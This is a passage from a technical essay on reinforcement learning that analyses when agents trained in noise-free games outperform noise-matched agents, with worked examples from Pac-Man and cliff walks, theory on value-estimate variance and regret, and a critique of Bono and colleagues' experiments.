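A policy trained without noise loses nothing at test time if the noise affects only a part of the reward that the agent can't influence. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a program that adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network, where the penalty is the number of users with a slow connection. That number depends heavily on how many customers are online. If the penalty is the sum of a part due to outside events and a part that the settings influence, the best policy for the second part alone is also best for the whole, and is often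 quicker to learn.

### Games that end and food that stays eaten

The discount equivalence doesn't hold for Pac-Man because the proof assumes a game that goes on forever, so that every policy collects the constant $c$ on every move. Pac-Man ends when the ghost catches him or when he clears the grid. A policy that keeps the game going longer therefore collects $c$ more often, so the constant can affect which policy is best. If a random position has positive value on average, the noise acts like a lower discount factor, which favours collecting rewards sooner, combined with a bonus for every move the game lasts, which favours survival.

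The table uses the corridor example, with its two-move route past a ghost and its four-move detour, to show roughly how much random jumps shift the ghost probability above which the detour is better. It assumes that a jump is worth 300 points on average.

| | No noise | Jumps on 4% of moves | Jumps on 16% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor only | 13.6% | 17.8% | 28.6% |
| With the bonus for survival | 13.6% | 14.9% | 17.6% |

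(A jump also changes the reward for the move, since Pac-Man may miss the pellet he was about to eat. The calculation allows for this by attaching rewards to the state in which he lands.)

The noise makes the risky route slightly more attractive because the jumps have more chances to interrupt a long detour. But the two effects largely cancel, and under the low noise the best move changes only if the ghost's probability lies between 13.6% and 14.9%. An agent that learned the clean game perfectly would choose wrongly only in that range, where the two routes are worth nearly the same.

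The food causes a different problem, because the arrangement of pellets is part of the state and the proof requires jumps to lead to the same states with the same probabilities from everywhere. Under the formula Bono and colleagues printed, a jump can reach any state on the game's list, including those in which eaten pellets are back on the grid. If the program instead leaves eaten food eaten, the possible destinations depend on what Pac-Man has eaten so far, and $c$ is no longer constant. Suppose a random position is worth 250 points with two pellets left and 350 with one left. Eating a pellet then makes every later jump worth 100 points more, or about 4 points a move at a 4% jump rate. This could change the best order in which to collect the food, though 4 points is small compared with the 200-point penalty for dying.

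These calculations suggest that a mismatch in injected noise lowers performance only slightly in Pac-Man, but they don't prove it. A grid may contain many close decisions, and the true shares of jumps may be higher than 4% and 16%.

### A path beside a cliff

The answer is different when the noise depends on where the agent stands. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a 5-step path along the edge of a cliff or by a safe 9-step path. It loses 1 point per step and another 100 if it falls, which ends the walk. Without noise, it would lose 5 points on the short path and 9 on the safe one, so a perfectly trained agent takes the short path.

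Now the walker slips over the edge with probability $p$ on each step of the short path. For a rough estimate, five chances to fall at 100 points each cost about $500p$, and the long path costs 4 extra steps. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.8%. An exact calculation has to allow for the steps that the walker no longer takes after a fall. The expected cost of the short path is

$$(1+100p)\sum_{k=0}^{4}(1-p)^k$$

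which reaches 9 when $p$ is about 0.83%.

| Slip chance per step | Score on the short path | Score on the long path | Mismatch cost of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −7.4 | −9 | 0 |
| 1% | −9.8 | −9 | 0.8 |
| 2% | −14.4 | −9 | 5.4 |
| 5% | −27.1 | −9 | 18.1 |
| 10% | −45.0 | −9 | 36.0 |

A slip chance of 1% already changes the best path, while random jumps on 4% of moves barely changed the choice in the corridor.

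At a slip chance of 5%, the matched agent could score 18 points below its best possible score and still tie with a clean-trained agent that had learned perfectly. If it can choose only between the two paths, the worst it can do is take the short one, as the clean-trained agent does, and tie again. It would score lower than the clean-trained agent only if it learned something worse than either path, such as wandering near the edge.

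The clean-trained agent doesn't have to lose either, if an error in what it learned happens to help in the noisy test. SARSA agents can benefit this way because they learn caution from their own random steps. If the walker picks one of four directions at random on 10% of its steps, it heads for the cliff on 2.5% of them. This is well above the break-even point, so it learns to take the long path. In the clean test, it scores 4 points lower than it would on the short path. In the test with 5% slips, it scores 18.1 points higher, which cancels the entire loss from the mismatch.

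Rathnam and colleagues tried something similar on a larger cliff walk with the same penalties of 1 and 100. Their planner assumed that it would sometimes act at random, and they expected the resulting caution to help where a single mistake is a disaster. It did help when the data came from random behaviour, but a different method did best when some of the data came from an optimal policy. They also point out that this noise differs from uniform jumps because the result of a random action depends on the state, even though its chance is the same everywhere. A random action on the edge can cause a fall, while one three squares away wastes a step. The noise therefore lowers the value of the squares on the edge and of any action that leads there.

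The same structure appears in a student exercise from the University of California, Berkeley's Pac-Man teaching material, on which Bono and colleagues built their games. In the version in Williams College's *Project 3*, a small reward lies close to the agent and a large one lies at the far end of a narrow bridge over a chasm. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 0.2, the optimal policy does not cross. Students have to change one of these numbers so that it does. The obvious solution is to remove the noise, since an agent that never slips cannot fall into the chasm. An agent trained that way and tested with the original noise would walk onto the bridge.

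### When training and test count points differently

A perfectly trained matched agent is guaranteed not to lose to a clean-trained one only if training and test discount later rewards in the same way, and game scores are often undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four extra steps of the long path count for less because they come late, and the long path becomes the better one at a slip chance of only 0.51%. At a slip chance of 0.7%, a matched agent trained perfectly with this discount factor therefore takes the long path and has an undiscounted score of −9. An agent trained perfectly without noise takes the short path and does better, averaging −8.4.

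This may matter for Pac-Man, where Bono and colleagues compare agents by mean reward. If that is an undiscounted total, the ideal agent for the low noise would play roughly as in a clean game with a discount factor of 0.96, counting only the effect of random jumps. The clean-trained agent learns with 0.9, while the matched agent plays as if its discount factor were 0.864, which is further from the ideal. Under the high noise, the ideal would be 0.84, so the clean-trained agent would give later rewards too much weight at 0.9 and the matched agent would give them too little at 0.756. These figures leave out the survival bonus, and they matter only if the different discount factors lead to different moves. Still, the scoring could in principle cause part of an indoor-training effect, and longer training would not remove that part.

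### Which decisions the noise changes

If training and test use the same scoring, the mismatch lowers the test score only if the noise changes which action is best. Noise that lowers the value of every action in a state by 50 points doesn't change the best action. Noise that lowers only the best action's value by 5 points changes it wherever its lead was less than 5. The short path beside the cliff leads by 4 points in the clean game, and a 1% chance of slipping lowers its score by 4.8 points, which is more than that lead.

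One can also add up the cost move by move. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the values under perfect play in the noisy game. For any policy $\pi$, the total loss is

$$V(\pi^*_N) - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

where $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states that the agent visits when it follows $\pi$ in the noisy game. Each term is the difference between the best action and the one that the policy takes. It is zero whenever the policy chooses a best action, even if training in the clean game gave the agent a completely wrong idea of what that action is worth. This is why bounds such as the simulation lemma, which limit the change in a policy's value, can be so far above the actual mismatch cost.

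The formula also gives little weight to states that rarely occur. In the corridor, an agent that trained with a 10% ghost and meets a 50% ghost loses about 243 points by going straight. If this position occurs in one game in 20 and the agent chooses well everywhere else, the mismatch loses it at most about 12 points per game. A matched agent that stopped training 13 points short of its best score would then score lower than a clean-trained agent that had learned its own training game perfectly.

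## Why might an agent learn better without noise?

A clean-trained agent can outperform the matched agent in the noisy game only if the matched agent has the larger learning error, so any explanation of the effect must show why noise makes learning worse. Both update rules shift a table entry by a fraction $\alpha$ towards a new target after every move. If the next state is random, the target differs from visit to visit, even when the agent takes the same action in the same state.

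Suppose an action has a 5% chance of losing 200 points, the penalty for dying in Pac-Man, and otherwise doesn't change the score. Its true value is −10, but on average 95% of its targets are 0 and 5% are −200, with a standard deviation of about 44 points. When $\alpha$ is 0.05, each loss lowers the entry by nearly 10 points. The effect of that loss halves about every 14 visits, and a new loss occurs every 20 visits on average, so the entry never settles.

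### Updates that never average out

The size of the remaining fluctuation follows from the update rule. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the targets and $v$ the variance of the entry after many visits. If the targets are independent, one more update leaves $v$ unchanged:

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

Bono and colleagues used a value of 0.05, which makes the fraction 1/39. The entry is therefore as unreliable as a plain average of 39 targets, even if the agent has seen thousands. In the example, its standard deviation is 44/√39, or about 7 points.

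Many decisions in the game depend on smaller differences than that. Eating a 20-point pellet on the fifth move instead of the fourth is worth about 1.5 points less. In the corridor example, going straight past a ghost that enters with probability 0.12 is worth about 10 points more than the detour. If the entries for two actions each have an independent, roughly bell-shaped error of 7 points, the worse action looks better about 15% of the time when the true difference is 10 points, and about 44% of the time when it is 1.5. The agent keeps whichever ranking is in the table when training stops.

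The clean-trained agent has this problem too, because the ghosts move at random in the clean game. How much the injected noise adds depends on how much positions differ in value. Suppose a random jump leads to a position worth as much on average as the normal next one, but with a standard deviation of 150 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, jumps on 4% of moves would alone leave an error of about 4 points in an entry, and jumps on 16% of moves about 9.

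The true errors are probably larger, because the targets are not independent. Each target contains the table's estimate for the next state, which drifts slowly as the agent learns. If that estimate fluctuates by 7 points and the agent updates both entries equally often, about half of the variance carries over to the current entry. This adds an error of about 4.4 points, compared with 1 point if the errors in successive targets were independent.

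Longer training does not remove this fluctuation if $\alpha$ stays the same. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces it but slows learning. After 20 visits, an entry's arbitrary starting value still has 36% of the weight if $\alpha$ is 0.05, and 82% if $\alpha$ is 0.01. The usual remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. With a step of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, the entry is the plain average of all its targets, and the error in the example falls to 1.4 points after 1,000 visits. This schedule can be slow in practice because it gives early targets, which rely on poor estimates of the next state, as much weight as later ones. If variance in the targets explains most of the indoor-training effect, then shrinking the steps should weaken the effect, while playing more games with $\alpha$ at 0.05 should change it little once the agent has visited the important states often.

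### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Q-learning adds a bias to this variance, because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. If four actions are all worth exactly 100 points and their estimates have independent errors of 7 points, each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages about 107. The general rule, which *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives from Jensen's inequality, is that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages:

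$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b Q(s',b)\Big] \ge \max_b \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',b)\big]$$

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt argued in 2010 that noise in the environment can cause such overestimation even when the agent stores its values in a table. The bias also accumulates, because each state's inflated value raises the estimate for the state before it. If every state had four equally good actions with errors of this size, the bias $b$ in the table entries would satisfy $b = 0.9(b + 7.2)$, which gives about 65 points.

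Overestimation harms the policy when some parts of the environment inflate the estimates more than others. A bias of 65 points on every action would not change the policy. *ADDQ* (2025) demonstrates uneven overestimation in a grid world with one region where outcomes are very random and rewards are low. A Q-learning agent strongly overestimates the actions that lead into this region and, once inside, also overestimates the actions that keep it there.

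*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) varied the average reward in a region with random rewards. It predicted that overestimation bias would help when the region was valuable, because the agent would be drawn to explore it, and hurt when it was not.

Injected noise is generated the same way in every state, so it should inflate the estimates fairly evenly. It still inflates the maximum most where several actions are about equally good. An open square with four such moves would be overestimated by up to 6 or 7 points relative to a corridor where one move is clearly best. That is enough to reverse a close decision, but it seems a smaller problem than the variance itself.

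SARSA reduces the bias only slightly, because its agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and so usually learns from that inflated estimate too. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables. It uses one to choose the action and the other to supply its value, so that a chance overestimate in one table doesn't affect both the choice and the value. But this method tends to underestimate instead, and it has its own trouble with the random region in the *ADDQ* grid world.

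Overestimation persists as long as the estimates fluctuate, so in a table it should fade along with the variance as the step size shrinks. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) points out, however, that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, overestimates even in fully deterministic environments because the network has its own sources of randomness. Clean training can therefore remove only part of the bias for such an agent.

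### How much more experience noise requires

Even an agent that averages perfectly needs more data when outcomes vary. Suppose the true values of two actions differ by 10 points, and the agent already knows what each next state is worth. If outcomes are certain, trying each action once shows which is better. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 44 points, the agent needs about 150 tries of each action before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

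Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, extend this reasoning to whole MDPs. They measure the randomness of an environment by

$$\mathbb{Q}^* = \max_{s,a,t}\Big(\mathrm{Var}\,[R(s,a)] + \mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big[V^*_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $V^*_{t+1}(s')$ is the value of the next state under perfect play from step $t+1$ on. For an algorithm called EULER, they prove that the total regret over $T$ steps grows at most like

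$$\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}^*\,S\,A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter mainly early in training. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per step, and the number of steps needed to bring this average below a given level is proportional to $\mathbb{Q}^*$. Twice the variance means twice the experience.

In a deterministic environment, $\mathbb{Q}^*$ is zero and the bound on total regret grows only logarithmically with $T$. Zanette and Brunskill observe that an agent designed for such environments needs to experience each transition only once to learn the whole model.

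Their measure also shows that noise does not always make an environment harder to learn. It depends on how much the possible next states differ in value, so a random jump between equally good positions adds nothing. $\mathbb{Q}^*$ is small in a deterministic environment, and it is also small when the next state comes from the same distribution whatever the agent does. In that second case, the agent only needs to learn which action gives the highest immediate reward. If the injected noise were strong enough to take all control away from Pac-Man, there would be little left to learn about the game.

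An upper bound on regret could be loose, so by itself it can't show that noise must slow learning. Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023) prove a lower bound in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*. For any algorithm and any level of variance $\mathcal{V}$ in the range they consider, there is an MDP in which the expected regret over $K$ games is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\mathcal{V}SAK}$, if rewards are scaled so that the total in each game is at most 1. They also give an algorithm whose regret matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. In deterministic environments, its regret is about $SA$, however many games it plays.

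That algorithm is model-based: it estimates the transition function and plans with the estimate. Q-learning and SARSA are model-free, since they store only values. The best guarantee Zhou and colleagues obtained for a model-free algorithm in a deterministic environment still grows with the fourth root of the number of games. They suspect this limit is fundamental, because a model-free algorithm keeps relying on old targets computed from estimates that were wrong at the time. So a table-based agent may gain less from a noise-free environment than the theory of model-based learning suggests.

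We can infer little from these bounds about the size of the effect in Pac-Man. The upper bounds apply to particular algorithms that explore systematically, not to Q-learning with ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration. The lower bound covers every algorithm, but it only guarantees that each one does this badly on some MDP, which need not be Pac-Man. The results for deterministic environments don't apply either, because the clean Pac-Man is not deterministic. The scale is also wrong for short runs. In a game with 1,000 states and four actions, $SA$ is 4,000, but regret over 1,000 games cannot exceed 1,000 when the return from each game is at most 1. The theory does support the direction of the effect, which is that an agent generally needs more games to learn equally well where next states differ more in value. This disadvantage disappears given enough games.

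### When noise helps an agent explore

Noise can also improve learning, by moving an agent into states that it would not otherwise have tried. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) found signs of this in small artificial environments, each with eight states and eight actions, built to test one difficulty at a time. With a set probability, the environment moved the agent to a random state other than the one its action should have led to. The agents were DQN, the original deep Q-learning method; Rainbow, an extended version of DQN; and A3C, which adjusts a policy directly while running several copies of the environment at once.

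Rajan and colleagues found that wrong moves on as few as 2% of training steps clearly lowered their agents' rewards during training. Noise lowers the score of even a perfect policy, so those rewards alone don't show how well the agents learned. When the agents were also tested without noise, the damage was much smaller, and A3C did better after noisy training than after clean training. DQN showed a slight tendency in the same direction. They suggest that A3C does not explore enough by itself and that the noise made up for this. The benefit was clear only when the noise in the rewards was low. Reward noise with a standard deviation above 1, the size of a normal reward in these environments, disrupted training too much.

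The tests were noise-free, so the result does not contradict the indoor-training effect, where the test is noisy. But it shows that noise can reduce learning error, whereas the effect requires noise to increase it. Rajan and colleagues saw the same reduction in some of the four Atari games to which they added transition noise. They attribute it to poorly tuned exploration, because a little transition noise acts almost like ε-greedy exploration.

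Random jumps resemble random exploration more closely in their small environments than in Pac-Man. In their program, each of the eight actions leads to a different one of the eight states, so a random action can reach any state that a random jump can. In Pac-Man, a jump can reach positions many moves away. Jumps also differ from exploration in how the agent learns from them. The agent credits the outcome of a random action to that action, but it credits the outcome of a jump to the action it intended, which adds to the variance of that action's targets. Exploring more would give the agent the new experience without the added variance.

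Noise can even reduce exploration. Suppose two actions have equal entries, and a single loss of 200 points lowers one of them by about 10. Under the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1.5, the agent then picks that action about once in 600 choices, so it rarely gets the experience needed to correct the entry. The error could persist through much more training, even with a shrinking step size, unless the agent explores by the ε-greedy rule instead. Whether noise increases or reduces exploration in a particular game therefore has to be measured.

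In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) report larger benefits from noisy training in simulated robot tasks, again with noise-free tests. They trained three algorithms on five tasks with many kinds and amounts of noise. The best noisy setting beat clean training in all 15 combinations of algorithm and task, in one case by 90%.

However, these are the best of many attempts, and some are hard to attribute to the noise. In one winning setting, the noise changed each reward by at most 0.001, yet the PPO algorithm's average score was 36% higher, at 2,294 instead of 1,686. With ten runs each, that difference is less than twice its standard error, and a difference of that size is unsurprising for the best of dozens of settings. Most of the winning settings added noise to observations or rewards. Only one changed the dynamics, and it did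 so by ending games early, not by changing the effects of actions.

### Mismatched training data in supervised learning

The question is easier to analyse in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers and its choices do not affect which examples it sees. Matched data need not be best in this setting. For example, a program might fit a straight line through the origin to noisy measurements at $N$ points, then predict at points close to zero, with a typical distance of 0.1. If it trains on points from the same narrow range, the noise makes the slope uncertain. Measurements at −1 and 1 determine the slope much better, which reduces the squared prediction error caused by the noise by a factor of 100.

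González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that it is not rare for mismatched training to beat matched training. González's thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), gives the details. The inputs were numbers between −1 and 1, drawn from 31 distributions with different shapes and widths. In the classification experiment, the right answer switched between two classes at one to five random points. For every pair of distributions, González trained on data from each and tested on the second both times, using 1,000 target functions and 100 data sets per function. Mismatched training won more than half of the comparisons in 14% of the pairs.

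In regression, where the program predicts a number, the share was 21% with 500 training examples, 30% with 100 and 20% with 3,000. These shares depend on which distributions González included, and matching was still better for most pairs. The gains also varied widely. In one worked case, the mismatch lowered the total error by only 0.1%. González also computed the best possible training distribution for a given test distribution, which he calls the dual distribution. Using it reduced the error by 46% for one test distribution and by 0.5% for another.

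In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a formula for the average test error when the training and test distributions differ. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples, and it also describes how certain very wide neural networks learn. In one experiment, the model had to tell handwritten eights from nines, and every image was equally likely to appear in the test. Canatar and colleagues used the formula to find how likely each image should be to appear in a training set of 30 to minimise test error. Training with these probabilities gave a lower test error than drawing images uniformly, and the probabilities favoured typical digits over odd-looking ones.

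The distribution that was best for 30 examples sometimes did worse than others at larger sample sizes, where the best distributions were closer to uniform. This suggests that a beginner with few examples should study clear cases, which is similar to the argument for practising tennis indoors.

The case in the same paper that most closely resembles clean training has an answer that depends on 60 features, but almost entirely on 40 of them. Canatar and colleagues compared training data in which all 60 features varied with data in which only the important 40 did. With fewer than 60 examples, the simpler data gave better predictions, even though all the features varied in the test. With many examples, it gave worse predictions because the program could not learn the effects of the other 20 features. If injected noise is like those 20 features, a clean-trained agent should have its greatest advantage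 early and lose it once the matched agent has enough experience.

Mismatch can also help by changing how often a learner sees each kind of case. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study tests that mix several kinds of data and find that training on proportions different from the test's can improve test performance in many settings. Suppose 90% of a test is of one kind and 10% of another, training on one kind doesn't help with the other, and the error on each kind is inversely proportional to its number of training examples. The best training set then has about 25% of the rarer kind, and its average error is 20% lower than with matched proportions. A reinforcement-learning agent also divides a limited number of visits among states, and it may not learn most by visiting them in the same proportions as in the test.

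This argument about limited data carries over to an agent in a game, but two assumptions behind it do not. In these supervised experiments, the right answer for each input stays the same between training and test, and only the frequency of the inputs changes. In a game, injected noise can change the best action, which is why the mismatch hurts performance. The experimenter also fixes the supervised training distribution in advance, whereas an agent's data come from its own policy. An early mistake can therefore keep the agent away from the states where it would discover the mistake.

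Removing noise from a game also makes the agent's targets more reliable. The supervised experiments leave out this advantage because González kept the noise in the answers equally strong under both training distributions.

More data would remove some of the supervised gains but not all. In González's analysis, the error from noisy answers shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If the target is too complex for the model, as when a program fits a straight line to a curve, a second part of the error remains and still depends on the training distribution. A table with a separate entry for every state and action has no such limit, so the table-based Pac-Man agents could not gain a lasting advantage this way, though agents that use neural networks could.

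## What did the Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout experiments find?

In theory, noise can slow an agent's learning so much that the agent would do better to train in a cleaner environment. Bono and colleagues tested whether this happens in small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In most of the comparisons they show, the agent trained in the cleaner game scored higher in the noisy game than the matched agent, which had trained in the noisy game. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is much less clear how large it is and whether it would remain if the matched agent had more suitable training.

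### A comparison with human players

The project began in 2022 at a summer school that Bono attended and where Madan was a teaching assistant. Bono and colleagues say in their video that they were interested in why people adapt to new situations so easily when trained agents do not. The first experiment in Bono's master's thesis, dated December 2022, therefore compares people with machines.

Bono averaged the results of 20 people. Each first played ten games of ordinary Pac-Man on each of two grids, and Bono kept only players who did well enough to count as experts on at least one grid. They then played noisy games for 30 to 40 minutes and got through about half of the 20 noise levels. Bono compared them with agents trained only in the clean game, 200 for each noise level. Bono chose grids on which people and agents did about equally well without noise, so that any difference would come from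 the noise.

The people did worse than the agents, and the gap was wider on the smaller grid. Bono attributes this to reaction time. When a jump moves Pac-Man across the grid, a person needs a moment to find him again, and on a small grid a ghost is more likely to be right beside him. The agents have no such delay. Bono suggests removing reaction time from later experiments, which a game that waits for each move would do. The result may reflect how fast people react rather than how well they adapt. The published paper omits this result, and in the video Bono says that the generalisation gap does not exist for humans, which seems to conflict with the only human data the project collected.

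In the thesis's second experiment, matched agents scored lower than clean-trained agents for every learning algorithm on both grids tested, v2 and v3. Bono had instead expected the experiment to show how learning curves change with noise. The thesis suggests that a very noisy game may be too unstructured for an agent to learn much from it, while an agent that has found the patterns in a cleaner version can still use them in the noisy one.

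In the first few rounds of training, the deep Q-learning agent (DQN) did worse than random play in the clean game, but not in the noisy ones. To see whether a noisy start would help, Bono also tried one mixed schedule, with noise in only the first 500 rounds. The agent learned more slowly but reached the same final score. The tennis story suggests the reverse schedule, learning the strokes indoors and then practising in the wind before the match, but neither the thesis nor the later papers report testing it.

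The 2024 preprint by Bono and colleagues added Pong, Breakout, a third Pac-Man grid and the SARSA algorithm. The final version, which has the tennis analogy in its title, appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025.

### Three games on small grids

Bono and colleagues wrote their own versions of all three games, building on Berkeley's Pac-Man course material. Noise injection requires a list of every state, and the original games have far too many to list. The paper calls its versions Atari games, but in the usual Atari benchmark an agent sees the screen of an emulated console game.

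The three Pac-Man grids, v2, v3 and v4, differ in size, walls and food, and are meant to be increasingly hard. All are small enough for a table-based agent. In the thesis, Bono also tried a larger grid from the course material, but the table-based agent played it so badly, even without noise, that Bono tested only DQN and people on it.

The thesis's program numbers the states using only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and works out the food separately. If the later program does the same, a jump moves the characters but doesn't put eaten pellets back on the grid.

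Two of the three kinds of ghosts, random and following, always make legal moves, but the third can teleport. In the preprint by Bono and colleagues, this third ghost moves like a random ghost with probability $1-p$, and with probability $p$ it picks one of the four directions at random, ignoring walls. If that direction leads into a wall, the ghost lands on a random square instead. In a corridor, two of the four directions are blocked, so the ghost teleports on 25% of its moves when $p$ = 0.5 and on 10% when $p$ = 0.2. Pac-Man still goes where the agent steers, which is not true under injected noise.

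In Pong, the agent controls one paddle and the computer the other, and each can move left, move right or stop. The game ends the first time either side misses the ball. The agent gets 500 points if the computer misses and −500 if the agent does, less 1 point per time step. The computer's paddle either moves at random or follows the ball with probability $p$ and moves at random otherwise. Breakout has one paddle, a ball and a wall of bricks. The agent gets 10 points for each brick, 500 for clearing the wall and −500 for losing the ball.

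Nothing in the clean version of Breakout appears to move at random, so a clean-trained agent's learning targets vary only because of its own exploration and changing estimates. In the clean versions of Pac-Man and Pong, the ghosts or the opposing paddle already make the targets vary, and injecting noise adds to that variation. If varying targets are the main reason matched agents learn badly, their relative disadvantage could well be largest in Breakout.

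### How training and scoring worked

For each comparison, Bono and colleagues trained 500 agents of each type for 1,000 games. After every 10 training games, each agent played 10 test games, so each learning curve has 100 points, each averaging 5,000 test games. They repeated this for Q-learning and SARSA, each with both ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration.

The agents were not tuned. Their learning rate, discount factor and Boltzmann temperature come from Cederborg and colleagues, who in 2015 used Pac-Man to study agents that learn from human teachers. The list of training parameters has no value for ε, and the description of the experiments doesn't cover whether agents stop exploring in test games. If they keep exploring, the scores in a game with cliffs or ghosts partly depend on how often an agent makes a random move near one.

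### Where each agent came out ahead

The table covers the comparisons in the paper's main text. All involve both low and high noise, except for two groups. In the comparisons with teleporting ghosts and following paddles, only the opponent's behaviour differs between training and test. For the two with Pac-Man's random ghost on v2 and v3, the main text doesn't include a noise level.

| Game | Learning method | Outcome in the test environment |
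|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man v4, random ghost | Q-learning and SARSA, both exploration rules | clean-trained agent ahead |
| Pac-Man v2, v3 and v4, following ghost | SARSA, ε-greedy | clean-trained agent ahead |
| Pac-Man v3, random ghost | Q-learning, Boltzmann | clean-trained agent ahead |
| Pac-Man v2, random ghost | not named | matched agent ahead at the end |
| Pac-Man v2 and v3, teleporting ghost | SARSA, ε-greedy | agent trained with the random ghost ahead |
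| Pong, two grids | SARSA, ε-greedy | clean-trained agent level or ahead |
| Breakout, two of three grids | SARSA, ε-greedy | clean-trained agent level or ahead |
| Pong, random and following paddles | SARSA, ε-greedy | agent trained against the other paddle ahead, by less |

On v4, the clean-trained agent led with every learning method at both noise levels and kept its lead until training stopped. This lead can't come only from Q-learning's use of the highest estimate, because it also appears with SARSA. It also can't come only from the Boltzmann rule, which can make an agent stop trying an action after one bad experience, because the lead appears with ε-greedy exploration too.

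Bono and colleagues describe the Pong and Breakout results in two ways. In the text, they write that the clean-trained agent is "on par with or better than" the matched agent, which allows for ties, but in the figure caption they write that it consistently does better. The difference matters because they count a clean-trained agent as generalising well even if it only does as well as the matched one. A tie is useful to someone who can't simulate the noise, but it isn't an indoor-training effect, which requires the clean-trained agent to do better.

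The matched agent won on the v2 grid with a random ghost. (The figure's caption has v3, but its label and the text have v2.) In the thesis, the clean-trained agent was ahead on this same grid. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. Half of the thesis's noise levels seem to vary the mean of the noise, which moves much more probability, and the thesis may have kept one set of random numbers throughout training. The later papers don't discuss the reversal, but it suggests at least that the outcome depends on details of the noise.

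The matched agent must also have won some Pac-Man and Pong games, because Bono and colleagues sorted each set into its wins and losses to study exploration. They don't report how many it won. They write that the clean-trained agent did better in "several" cases, while MIT News describes the effect as consistent across games and variations. "Several" is the safer description because there is no tally.

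The appendix extends the Pac-Man experiments to DQN, with 10,000 training games and 50 agents instead of 1,000 games and 500 agents. The extra games make sense because DQN learned these small grids more slowly than a table did in the thesis. But with a tenth as many agents, random error in the average is about three times as large for the same spread between agents. The appendix covers all three grids, injected noise and teleporting ghosts, but only ε-greedy exploration. Bono and colleagues don't rely much on these results, since they still list deep reinforcement learning among the open questions.

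The appendix also tests clean-trained agents with the standard deviation of the noise set to 0 and to 1. It has no matched agents at these extremes, so it shows how performance falls with noise but not whether the indoor-training effect grows. A matched agent at zero noise would have been a useful check on the code, because it would be the same as a clean-trained agent and any gap between the two would have to be a programming error. The thesis's odd result with almost no noise is a reason to run this check.

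### Sixty games, but fewer contests

The paper's headline number is 60 game variations. Its overview table allows a breakdown:

| | No added noise | Low or high noise | Teleporting ghost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 9 | 18 | 6 | 33 |
| Pong | 6 | 12 | – | 18 |
| Breakout | 3 | 6 | – | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 36 | 6 | 60 |

The 18 games without added noise serve as training environments for the others but offer no comparison of their own, because an agent matched to a clean game is already clean-trained. That leaves 36 cases with injected noise, 6 with teleporting ghosts, and 4 that pair random with following paddles in Pong (on two grids with two values of $p$), for a total of 46. Running each with two algorithms and two exploration rules gives up to 184 comparisons.

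The 184 comparisons are not independent. The 36 noisy games are 18 games, each at two noise levels, and the same clean-trained agents can be tested at both. The 18 games are variations on eight grids, which all share the same core code, the same noise method and similar rewards, with hundreds of points for winning and very little for anything else. If one of these shared features favours clean training, it does so in every comparison.

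A single solid case would be enough to show that the effect exists. But for estimating how often to expect it in a new game, the relevant sample size is the number of grids, and eight is small, particularly when one of them has a result that goes the other way.

### How big is the difference?

Bono and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of their comparisons. If the two types of agent really had equal average scores, gaps as large as the ones they found, or larger, would be very rare. Even with 184 comparisons, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the gaps are real, at least for these games and settings.

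But with 500 agents of each type, the test can detect small differences. It reaches p = 0.001 when the two averages differ by about 0.21 standard deviations. At that difference, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen clean-trained agent beats a randomly chosen matched agent about 56% of the time. The true advantage may be far larger, but a p-value can't show its size, and the text gives no average scores or differences in points, so readers can judge it only from the curves.

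The error bars on those curves are puzzling because, according to the caption, they show the standard deviation across the 500 agents and are too small to see. Each agent's score at each point is the average of only ten games, and in Pac-Man a win and a death differ by at least 700 points. For an agent that wins half its games, the standard deviation is about 350 points for a single game and about 110 for the average of ten. Bars that long would be visible unless nearly every game ended the same way. Bars too small to see would make sense if they showed the standard error of the overall average, which would be about 5 points. The distinction affects how to read the figures, since a gap of 30 points would be six standard errors but only about a quarter of the standard deviation across agents.

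The appendix also has a summary measure based on the area under each learning curve, which reflects performance throughout training, not just at the end. If a clean-trained agent leads by 100 points for the first 200 games and is level with the matched-trained agent for the remaining 800, its average lead is 20 points even though its final policy is no better. Faster learning is useful when training is expensive, but it is a different advantage from a better final policy.

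### Did the matched agent have a fair chance?

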